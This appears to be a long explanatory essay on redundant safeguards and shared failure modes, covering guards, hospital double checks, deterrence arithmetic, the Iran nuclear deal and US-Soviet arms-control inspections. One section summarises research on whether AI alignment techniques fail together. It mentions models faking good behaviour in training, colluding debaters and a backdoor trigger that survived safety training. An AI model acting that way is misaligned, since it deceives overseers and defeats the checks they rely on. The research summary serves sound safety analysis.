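A common-mode error is a fault in one component that disables the rest. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's illustration, in which each extra jet engine is both a backup and one more thing that can catch fire. In a similar example from Downer, an aircraft can fly on one engine, each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight, and a tenth of failures are explosions that destroy the aircraft. The chance of disaster is 10% with one engine and 2.8% with two, but it rises to 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. In the beta-factor model, extra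 layers eventually stop helping, but in this example engines beyond the second increase the risk because each adds its own chance of destroying the aircraft.

Guards can be a danger of this kind. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear facilities. An inspectorate faces the same problem if each new inspector who knows the inspection schedule might sell it.

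Shirking arises because people, unlike engines, know they have backups. A guard who expects a colleague to watch the fence may watch it less closely.

Overcompensation means taking greater risks because the backups seem to make them safe. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in its booster rocket. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after an official reminded them that there was a second O-ring behind the first. The cold had weakened both rings. Others attribute the launch to schedule pressure, or to an engineering culture that had gradually come to accept the risk, so the case does not establish how strong overcompensation is.

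In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards are not independent components but disputed how much this matters. Sagan's model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead lowered it by a proportion, either 15% or 5%. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds under each assumption.

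| Guards | Minus 15 points each (Sagan) | Minus 15% each (Bunn) | Minus 5% each (Bunn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

The collapse at six guards therefore follows from Sagan's choice of subtraction. Bunn knew of no public data on how strong shirking is, and pointed out that larger forces have advantages too. Guards at some US plants said they would probably run from an attack because they were outgunned, but might stay and fight if they had more colleagues. A larger force also makes it possible to require that nobody does a critical task alone, and one traitor among twenty guards does less damage than one among five.

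Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* partly supports Sagan with a simulation. In the model, common-mode errors caused security to fall as guards were added, and shirking wasted effort and made those errors worse. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security. These results depend on the relationships built into the model, so they show how a guard force could backfire but do not show that any real one has.

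### Second checks in hospitals

Hospitals provide some measured evidence on shirking, since many require a second nurse to check high-risk medicines before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medicines given when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, so the second nurse prevented about 29% of the errors. If that nurse had independently caught nine in ten errors, the error rate would have fallen to about 0.3 per 1,000.

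Shirking is one possible reason for the small effect, and the oncology survey mentions diffused responsibility as a known concern. The second nurse may also read the same misleading label as the first, or barely check. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double-check. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles. It also notes that some checks are "primed", meaning one nurse tells the other what to expect. A signed form then records two checks when there was in effect only one.

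Other results are mixed. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched from double to single checks for certain medicines and had four reported errors in seven months, against five in the same months a year earlier, but these numbers are too small to show much. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, did not find significantly more frequent errors in units without a second check during preparation than in units that double-checked every drug. *Incidence and root causes of medication errors by anesthetists*, a survey at eight Ethiopian hospitals, linked inconsistent checking to more errors and cites a randomised US trial in which double-checked doses had fewer errors. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* found fewer omitted doses with double checks, but also cites a systematic review that judged the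 overall evidence insufficient, partly because most studies had not established whether the two checks were independent.

A second check therefore probably helps, but much less than multiplying the two checks' failure rates would suggest. None of these studies separates shirking from the other causes, and none gives good evidence for Sagan's stronger claim that adding people can make the whole system worse. The practical lesson for an inspectorate is to have the second inspector take a new measurement before seeing the first inspector's result.

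### A cheater looks for the shared hole

A state that plans to cheat can choose the violations that are most likely to be missed. Accidents involve no such choice. Volcanic ash reaches aircraft regardless of how vulnerable their engines are, and a tired nurse makes mistakes regardless of how likely a colleague is to check the drug. In the beta-factor example, three layers miss about 1% of violations because only a few violations happen to fall into the shared hole. If A knows where the hole is, it can put every violation there, and the miss rate rises from about 1% to 100%.

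The share of violations that B misses then depends mainly on how likely A is to find the weakness the layers have in common. If A has a one-in-five chance of finding it and otherwise cheats without knowing about it, B's three layers miss about 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0107, or 21% of violations. Adding more layers with the same weakness leaves that figure almost unchanged.

A can also create a common cause of failure. It may bribe the official who escorts all the inspectors, or build a roof that blocks every kind of overhead camera. It can omit a warehouse from its declaration, knowing that B's satellites and inspectors both work from the declared list. Bunn observes that security is harder to design than safety because an intelligent attacker may think of a method the designers did not. Nuclear sites therefore employ "red teams", who play the attackers and look for weaknesses before real attackers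 do.

Layers can share political weaknesses as well as technical ones. For example, the many inspection and sanctions provisions of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran all depended on the parties' political will to maintain it.

### Do AI safety techniques share failure modes?

AI developers also layer their safeguards, hoping that if one technique fails, another will contain a dangerous system. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions.

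Dung and Mai compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three need few extra resources and fit easily into current practice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A variant uses ratings from another AI, and "weak-to-strong generalisation" trains a capable model on the judgements of a weaker supervisor. These three share almost all their failure modes. For instance, all three depend on answers being easier to judge than to produce. They might also all fail if a model learned early on to behave well during training while keeping other goals, much as a state might comply only when it expects inspectors.

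Two more of the techniques complement each other better. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose a deceptive system but fails if the debaters collude. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, is not threatened by collusion but might be by early deception. Both still depend on good behaviour in training carrying over to new situations. Only one of the seven approaches, a proposed "Scientist AI" that answers questions but pursues no goals, avoids that problem. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be considerably less capable than its rivals, so developers would have a strong incentive not to use it.

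Dung and Mai's comparison rests on theoretical judgement, and they call it exploratory. It identifies conditions under which several techniques could fail, but it gives no β and no estimate of how often the failures would coincide. They cite some experimental support for the worry from a 2024 study, in which three standard training methods, even in combination, failed to remove a hidden trigger for bad behaviour from a language model. They advise that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual failure modes to a more reliable one that fails when the others do, which agrees with the beta-factor arithmetic.

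### Testing for independence

B can check each pair of layers for a single event that would disable both. Six kinds of shared dependence are each worth asking about separately.

| Dependence | Question about two layers | Example of a shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical signal | Could one roof, cloud or shield hide a violation from both? | Two satellites that both photograph in visible light |
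| Supplier | Do both use parts or software from the same maker? | Cameras and seals that run the same faulty code |
| Staff | Do the same people install, maintain or interpret both? | One analyst who reads the photographs and the inspection reports |
| Funder | Could one budget decision stop both? | Two monitoring bodies that depend on one government's money |
| Legal basis | Would one withdrawal or court ruling end both? | Inspections and data exchanges under the same treaty |
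| Starting information | Do both begin from the same list? | Satellites and inspectors that look only at declared sites |

The aviation industry has tried several of these separations. Some aircraft measure altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite navigation, so a fault in one method need not affect the others. When both engines of a twin-engine aircraft that flies across oceans need the same maintenance job, the airline must have a different person do it on each engine. Huber's proposal for checking satellites follows the same principle, because the second look at a suspicious satellite would measure a different kind of radiation from the first.

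Even separate safeguards can fail together. Downer notes that violent shaking can damage both a pressure gauge and a thermometer. Separate design teams with similar training and the same specification tend to produce similar designs. If every team builds its engine to survive a four-pound bird, a twenty-pound swan threatens all the engines. Experiments suggest that differently designed backups are safer than identical ones but less safe than fully independent ones would be.

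B can also stage violations and count how often all its layers miss the same one. With 200 staged violations against the three layers in the beta-factor example, the chance of at least one joint miss is about 18% if the layers are independent and about 88% if a tenth of their misses are shared. A joint miss would therefore be a strong warning, and its details would help B find the cause.

A clean result would be less informative, because staged violations test only the weaknesses that somebody anticipated, and nobody had anticipated volcanic ash. Tests also cannot confirm extremely low rates of joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practicable experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical software needs.

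An agreement that calls for independent layers also has to define "independent". When Boeing sought approval for the 747-400, American and European regulators had identically worded rules on the segregation of backup wiring, but the Europeans read "segregation" more strictly. Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in the process.

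## How monitoring, penalties and guarantees support one another

Independent layers of monitoring raise the chance that state B discovers a violation in time. State A's temptation to cheat depends on that chance, on what A could gain, and on how B would respond to a violation it discovered. Monitoring and punishment can therefore partly make up for each other's weaknesses, and a short calculation shows to what extent.

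### When cheating does not pay

Set A's payoff from compliance at zero. If A cheats and B does not find out in time, A gains an amount G. If B does find out in time, it denies A that gain, for instance by matching A's extra launchers, and it may also punish A. Let P be what the punishment would cost A, and s the chance that B actually imposes it. D is the detection probability on the route A would use, worked out from the separate layers as before. A's expected payoff from cheating is then

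(1 − D)G − DsP

Cheating does not pay if this is zero or less, which means that G must be no larger than D(G + sP). The condition for deterrence is therefore

D ≥ G / (G + sP)

Suppose G is 10 and P is 20. The table shows how the required D rises as punishment becomes less certain, and how many independent layers B needs if each detects 40% of violations.

| Chance of punishment, s | Required D | Layers needed |
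|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | No number is enough |

Two such layers give D = 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64. That is more than enough if punishment is certain, but slightly too low if the chance of punishment, s, is 0.25. B could close the gap by adding a third layer, which would bring D to 0.78, or by keeping two layers and raising s to 0.3, which might take far fewer resources.

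In the last row, B never punishes, so A loses nothing by trying to cheat. B would then need perfect detection just to make A indifferent between cheating and complying. Stronger monitoring can offset a weaker penalty within limits, but it cannot replace punishment altogether.

The condition depends only on the product of the penalty's size and its likelihood, so B gains nothing from a threat that is twice as severe but half as believable. More severe threats tend to be less believable, because carrying them out usually does more harm to the party imposing them. If B replaces a penalty of 20 that it would impose half the time with one of 60 that it would impose a tenth of the time, sP falls from 10 to 6 and the required D rises from 0.5 to about 0.63.

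The condition also assumes that B can take away A's gain once it discovers the violation. Sometimes B can't, for example when A has already learned how to build a better weapon. A then keeps G even if it is caught and punished, and the condition becomes D ≥ G/(sP). With the same numbers, D must be at least 0.5 if punishment is certain. If s is 0.25, D would have to be at least 2, which is impossible for a probability, so no amount of monitoring would deter A.

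All these values are A's own estimates. B may have good satellites and firmly intend to punish violations, but this deters A only to the extent that A believes it.

### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé asked "After Detection—What?" in the title of a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, and Roberts calls this the fundamental question of arms control compliance.

The condition shows why restoring the balance, the milder of Iklé's two military responses, deters so little. Restoration takes back G but adds nothing to P, so a government that plans to do no more is in the last row of the table. The penalty has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from world opinion and the anger of the injured country, but A can't easily predict its size or duration. Going beyond restoration can make P very large, but s is low if A doubts that B would accept the burden of doing so.

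### Six ways to change the terms

**Reciprocal withdrawal** means that B stops observing the limits once A has broken them. B needs no one's permission, so s can be high, and P is whatever B's restraint was worth to A. In the Prisoner's Dilemma table at the start, A gains 1 for each year that it cheats undetected and loses 1 for each year of open rivalry. If B were sure to stay out for ten years after discovering one year of cheating, P would be 10 and a D of about 0.09 would be enough to deter A. But the threat doesn't deter a state that would welcome the rivalry. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned, and left the treaty in 2019, but Russia kept the missile.

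**Automatic sanctions** raise s by removing the decision to punish, or by making it harder not to punish. Legislators can still weaken them. A 1994 US law required sanctions on any state, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that tested a nuclear device. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, and the United States imposed the sanctions, but by October Congress had given the president power to waive many of them. Sanctions that leave no room for judgement also apply to false alarms and honest mistakes as readily as to real violations.

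**A deposit or hostage** makes punishment nearly certain, because someone else already holds what A would lose. P cannot exceed the value of the deposit. If D is 0.64 and G is 10, a deposit of about 5.6 is enough to deter A, but if D is only 0.4, the deposit has to be 15. The holder may be tempted to keep the deposit whatever A does, so a neutral bank is a better holder than B. Money that a rival has already frozen can serve a similar purpose. *The Jerusalem Post*'s "Regime's uranium to be diluted in Iran, with IAEA supervision, MoU establishes" quotes the leaked text of a June 2026 memorandum under which the United States and Iran were to agree on a mechanism for giving Iran access to its frozen assets.

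**An outside guarantor** adds another state that might punish A. If B has a 0.25 chance of punishing A and a guarantor independently has the same chance, s rises to about 0.44 and the required D falls from 0.67 to 0.53. B's two layers would then be enough. But guarantors are seldom independent, since each may wait for the other to act. Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed Germany's western borders and the demilitarised Rhineland. When German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, neither the guarantors nor France used force.

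Domestic law can change every term at once. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the activities it bans a crime at home. An official who might go to prison for joining a secret programme has a reason to refuse, which makes cheating harder and reduces G. The official also has a reason to report the programme, which increases D. Prosecution penalises individuals, who may fear punishment more than their government fears sanctions. This works best where prosecutors and courts are independent of the government, because otherwise a government that orders a violation can also stop the prosecution.

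**Staged steps** reduce what A can gain by cheating at any one time. If the parties divide an exchange into five steps, so that A can gain only 2 by cheating on the current one, the required D falls from 0.67 to 0.29, with the penalty still at 20 and s at 0.25. P also grows to include the benefits of later steps, which A forfeits if B catches it early. The last step is the weakest because A has no later benefits to lose.

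### What the Iran deal combined

The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, used most of these mechanisms together. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. The IAEA checked the limits, and the UN Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231.

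| Part of the deal | What it covered | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment limits | Uranium enriched to at most 3.67%, a stock of at most 300 kg, and about 5,000 working centrifuges | More time to respond, so a higher D |
| Continuous monitoring | Enrichment plants, centrifuge manufacture and the supply of uranium ore | Higher D at declared and hidden sites |
| Procurement channel | Iran's purchases of nuclear-related goods abroad | Higher D for secret supply |
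| Staged sanctions relief | Oil sales, banking, frozen funds and, later, arms and missile restrictions | Higher P, because Iran had more to lose |
| Snapback | Return of earlier UN sanctions | Higher s |

Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to less than 5%, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. The US government estimated that under the limits on Iran's enrichment, Iran would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months. The limits were also easy to interpret. If inspectors found uranium enriched to 20%, that would be a violation whatever Iran intended to do with it.

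A hidden enrichment plant would have needed uranium, centrifuges and imported parts. Inspectors could follow ore from Iran's mills for 25 years and watch the production of key centrifuge parts for 20, so Iran would have had to evade them at several steps before the hidden plant produced anything. The procurement channel covered imports, with a working group of the parties reviewing each proposed purchase and the Security Council making the final decision. Any nuclear-related purchase outside the channel was a breach, even if the goods had an innocent use.

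If the IAEA wanted to enter an undeclared site and Iran objected, the dispute could last at most 24 days. A commission of the eight parties would settle it by a vote of five, so Iran, Russia and China could not block an inspection even together. Critics said 24 days was long enough to remove small items, though traces of uranium are hard to clean up.

Iran had to act before it received most of the sanctions relief. It removed centrifuges and shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, and the main sanctions ended in January 2016 only after the IAEA had confirmed these steps. Further restrictions were to end in 2023 and 2025.

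The snapback was the most unusual device in the Iran nuclear deal. Ordinarily the Security Council has to vote for sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Under Resolution 2231, a party to the deal that alleged serious non-performance could notify the Council, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that vote, so Russia and China had accepted a procedure in which their own vetoes could not protect Iran.

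The drawback of the snapback was that it could only be used in full. Iran had announced that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop observing the deal, so using the snapback would probably end the agreement. It was a credible response to a rush to build a bomb, but much less credible as a response to a stockpile slightly over the limit.

### The US withdrawal and Iran's response

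President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018 and restored US sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's main limits. Trump objected that these limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. The sanctions also applied to foreign companies, so many European firms left Iran even though their governments still supported the deal.

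This weakened deterrence in a way that the basic condition does not capture. A penalty deters only if compliance avoids it. Let c be the chance that A suffers the same penalty without having been caught cheating. The condition then becomes

D ≥ G / (G + (s − c)P)

Suppose that G = 10 and P = 20, that punishment for cheating is certain, and that good behaviour has a 0.75 chance of the same punishment. The required D is then 0.67, the same as when a cheater is punished only a quarter of the time. If c equals s, Iran would do no worse by cheating than by complying. After 2018 Iran faced the US sanctions in any case and could still avoid only the European and UN penalties.

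In 2019 Britain, France and Germany tried to restore some of the benefit by setting up INSTEX, a company to handle trade with Iran without using dollars. Companies valued the American market far more than the Iranian one, so INSTEX completed only one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. The Europeans could promise to keep observing the deal, but they could not guarantee its economic benefits.

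Iran waited a year and then reduced its compliance in steps. In 2019 it exceeded the stockpile and enrichment limits and resumed enrichment at Fordow, an underground plant. In December 2020 its parliament passed a law requiring the government to break the deal, through higher enrichment and fewer inspections, unless Iran received sanctions relief. In February 2021 Iran ended the additional monitoring, in April it began enriching to 60%, and in June 2022 it removed 27 surveillance cameras.

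Iran committed most of these breaches openly and presented them as reversible pressure on the other parties, so they were not failures of detection. Inspectors also kept some access under Iran's separate safeguards agreement, which every non-nuclear member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty must have. That agreement had a different legal basis, so it stayed in force after the deal's own monitoring ended, and the IAEA could still count enriched uranium at declared plants until June 2025.

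### The snapback and its aftermath

Britain, France and Germany did not take Iran's breaches to the Security Council until August 2025, six years after the first one. The snapback option was due to expire that October. The three countries offered to postpone snapback if Iran restored access for inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States, but the parties reached no agreement.

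War began before the procedure was complete. In June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in noncompliance because it had not cooperated with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in. The UN sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalise ballistic missile development (Associated Press, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*).

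The snapback worked as its drafters had planned, but it restored only the legal penalty. Governments still had to enforce the sanctions, which Russia and China regarded as illegal. The snapback also revived a panel of experts to report on violations. The drafters had removed the veto over the return of sanctions, but not over this monitoring. The panel's members could be appointed only by consensus, and *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council went a whole year without agreeing on them. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate that eleven members supported.

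Russia argued that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October 2025 and left no legal basis for the panel, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. The US representative replied that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. France promised to study how to ensure that governments enforce the sanctions. Associated Press raises the possibility of copying the arrangement for North Korea, in which a group of governments took over the monitoring after a Russian veto ended the UN panel in 2024. Such a group can publish evidence, but Russia and China are unlikely to accept its findings.

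A week before the veto, the IAEA's board had voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says that the previous referral, in 2006, led to a series of sanctions resolutions, but that action is unlikely this time because Russia and China oppose it. The voting rules were the same on both occasions, but s had changed because two permanent members no longer wanted to punish Iran.

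The bombing was also a penalty, and a much heavier one than any in the deal. It destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating, but it ended most of the monitoring. Iran has since refused access to the bombed sites, and by November 2026 inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power reactor, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The IAEA could not verify what had happened to 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors would normally check such material every month.

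Iran had declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors had to cancel a visit planned for the day the strikes began and have been unable to check the declaration. The IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant.

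The United States has since offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. Informants might provide some of the information that inspectors used to gather. But Iran cited the reward in a letter to the IAEA about the need to keep inspection information confidential, so the offer may have made inspections harder to restore.

Each side blames the other for the lost access. In a joint statement reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and cited the IAEA's view that no technical reason prevents inspections. Iran's ambassador replied that this reverses cause and effect and blames the victim, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has a real security concern, since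 the United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026 and Trump has threatened more strikes on nuclear sites, but its refusal also hides the fact other governments most want to know.

### Did the design or the politics fail?

People who blame the Iran nuclear deal's design for its failure point first to the expiry dates. The limit on centrifuge numbers was to last ten years and the limits on enrichment fifteen. This made the last stage of the exchange weak, because a government could comply until the limits expired, collect the benefits and then expand its programme legally. The deal also left out missiles and regional conflicts, which gave its opponents in Washington a reason to reject it even while Iran complied.

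A seemingly stronger criticism of the Iran nuclear deal's design is that nearly all of the enforcement was aimed at Iran. If Iran violated the deal, the other parties could restore sanctions, and no country could veto the move. Iran could respond to a US violation by complaining to the commission and then reducing its own compliance, but it held no deposit and had no guarantor able to make up the loss. Because the deal was not a ratified treaty, a new US president could also leave it without asking Congress.

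Those who blame the politics reply that monitoring worked as the parties intended. Iran stayed within the main limits while it received sanctions relief and exceeded them only after the United States withdrew. More cameras or inspectors would not have prevented the withdrawal. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, makes a related argument about the great powers, that both sides must be open to an agreement in principle before it is useful to ask how to enforce one. Weisiger also expects a significant faction in Congress to oppose almost any arms control agreement a president reached, arguing that it concedes too much.

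The order of events favours the political explanation for why the deal broke down, but it does not show that the deal would have lasted otherwise, because the most important limits never reached their expiry dates. The two explanations also overlap, since the design was one-sided largely because no other design was politically possible in the United States. A treaty would have been harder for Trump to leave, but President Barack Obama did not have the support of the two-thirds of the Senate needed to ratify one. A large deposit from the United States would have faced the same opposition.

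The negotiators of 2026 did not solve this problem. Under the memorandum that the United States and Iran drew up in June, Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not permanently end them, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). A waiver preserves the threat of punishment, which raises s, but a president can also revoke it when Iran has done nothing wrong, which raises c. Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Iran ruled out inspections of its bombed nuclear sites as the first round of talks on a fuller agreement ended. Fighting broke out again in September. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reports that in November Trump called renewed US attacks "highly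 unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks. By December he was casting doubt on the talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026).

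## How arms treaties combined satellites, data exchanges and inspections

The inspectors who monitored the Iran deal used methods that the United States, the Soviet Union and the IAEA had developed over half a century. The older agreements have long enough records to show which layer of verification detected each violation and which violations every layer missed. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* describes a verifiable treaty as an "interlocking web" of provisions that discourage cheating, make it more expensive or reveal it sooner.

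### Satellites on their own

From 1972 until 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union checked compliance with limits on each other's long-range missiles almost entirely through national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations. Satellite photographs can be used to count missile silos, submarines and heavy bombers, because these are large and hard to hide. The photographs don't show what is inside a building or how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

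The Soviet Union regarded foreign inspectors as spies. It also objected to satellites until it launched its own photographic satellite in 1962, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990). The first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in 1972, protected satellites by barring each side from interfering with the other's technical means of verification or concealing its forces in ways that impeded them.

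SALT II, signed in 1979, made satellite photographs easier to interpret. For example, bombers that could carry nuclear cruise missiles had to differ from similar bombers that could not, in ways a satellite could see. The treaty also restricted the encryption of telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, but let the country running the test decide which data the other side needed.

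US monitoring detected a lot in these years, including encrypted telemetry, a new missile called the SS-25 and a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that the problem in most such cases was the Soviet Union's unwillingness to change its behaviour, rather than a failure of detection. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, and the Krasnoyarsk radar stood far inland. American satellites spotted it in 1983. For years the Soviet government insisted that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. It admitted the violation only in 1989, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet foreign policy.

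### The INF Treaty lets inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles travelled on trucks and fitted inside ordinary sheds, so satellites alone could not have verified the ban.

Each side first declared how many missiles it had at each location. Inspectors then had 60 days to visit every declared base and check the count, with 133 bases on the Soviet side and 31 on the American. Other teams watched as crews burned, blew up or cut apart the missiles, and inspectors could return to each base once it was empty. Each side could also make 185 short-notice visits to declared sites, at 20 a year for three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for five more.

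About 30 American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, just west of the Ural Mountains, because occasional visits would not have caught new missiles leaving the factory. The plant assembled the SS-25, which the treaty permitted but which resembled the banned SS-20. The inspectors stayed in shifts of around three weeks and checked what came out of the gate. From 1990 they had an X-ray machine to make sure that no SS-20 was hidden inside an SS-25 casing. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Magna, Utah, but had no X-ray machine.

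By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and 825 launchers, according to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress* (2005). A US government report listed six Soviet violations, including two missiles left at a base after they should have been removed, errors in the declared data, and ten days in March 1990 when Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray missiles. The two governments settled most of these by correcting the data or agreeing on a new procedure. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the US Senate, attributed the violations mostly to sloppiness and judged none militarily significant.

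The inspections missed 72 SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. The United States learned of them only in early 1990, when East Germany announced that it was eliminating its own. The Soviet Union declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s, so it had left nearly a quarter of the known total undeclared.

Every inspection had started from the same declared list, and the treaty gave inspectors no right to visit suspicious sites that were not on it. The US negotiators had not asked about missiles that the Soviet Union shared with allies, partly because they did not want to discuss West Germany's Pershing missiles.

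The inspections ended in 2001, although the ban had no expiry date. When Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, US intelligence agencies had to detect it by their own means. The treaty allowed fixed launchers for testing missiles meant for ships or aircraft. The agencies concluded that Russia had flown the missile over a prohibited distance from a fixed launcher and over a shorter distance from a mobile one. Detection was not enough to save the treaty, which collapsed in 2019.

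### START and the mobile missile

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited long-range weapons, most of which satellites could count. The main difficulty was mobile missiles, which are hard to count because they move on trucks or trains to avoid being targeted by an enemy.

Suppose the Soviet Union had wanted 20 more road-mobile missiles than it declared. The Congressional Research Service describes several overlapping checks under START that could have exposed them. The missiles would first have had to leave the assembly plant, which was fenced and had only one exit for vehicles large enough to carry one. Inspectors measured what passed through that exit. Every permitted mobile missile also had a serial number in a shared database, so an inspector who came across an extra one at a base would find no entry for it.

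Hiding the extra missiles among permitted ones during an exercise would also have been risky. Each side had to notify the other when mobile missiles left their main bases for an exercise, so the other side knew when to look. Soviet officers also could not report an old missile as scrapped and then keep it, because they had to destroy it by a procedure that the United States could check.

None of these measures dealt with missiles that the Soviet Union might have built and hidden before the counting started, and the United States was unsure how many the Soviet Union had made. START therefore added a right to inspect certain suspect sites, which the INF Treaty had lacked. After 15 years of counting, US officials worried much less about missiles hidden in the 1980s, because any that existed would have been old and probably poorly maintained.

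### New START counts warheads

New START, signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. Its checks were simpler and cheaper than START's.

| | INF | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-notice inspections a year | 20, then 15, then 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Factories | Permanent watch at one plant on each side | Permanent watch at plants that assembled mobile missiles | 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the plant |
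| Serial numbers | Not a main check | Mobile missiles | All long-range missiles and heavy bombers |
| Warheads | Banned missiles destroyed, so no warhead limit | A fixed number assigned to each type of missile | The actual number on each missile |

START assigned every missile of a given type the same number of warheads, so counting missiles was enough to calculate the total. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which satellites cannot see. Twice a year, each side declared its total number of warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. When inspectors arrived at a base, their hosts told them how many warheads were on each missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts showed them its warheads under covers that hid the design but not the number.

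A host that had added warheads could either list them, revealing the excess, or lie about a missile that the inspectors might pick next. Each side could make ten such inspections a year. If a tenth of a country's missiles carried more warheads than it had listed, and inspectors chose missiles at random from the whole force, the chance of finding at least one in a year would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If only one missile in a hundred carried extra warheads, the chance would be about 10%. The inspections were therefore much more likely to catch large-scale cheating than cheating with a handful of missiles.

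The other eight inspections each year covered places such as storage depots and repair shops. Inspectors had kept a permanent watch at Votkinsk, sometimes going months without a missile to inspect, until START expired in December 2009. New START did not bring the watch back. By then Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year to its force. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the 48-hour notices made it easier for satellites to follow each new missile from the plant to its destination. The *New START Treaty Implementation Update* reports that each side used all 18 of its inspections in 2011.

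### What the United States lost when inspections stopped

The two sides suspended inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western efforts to defeat it in Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States withheld its own data in response. Russia said it would still keep to the numerical limits.

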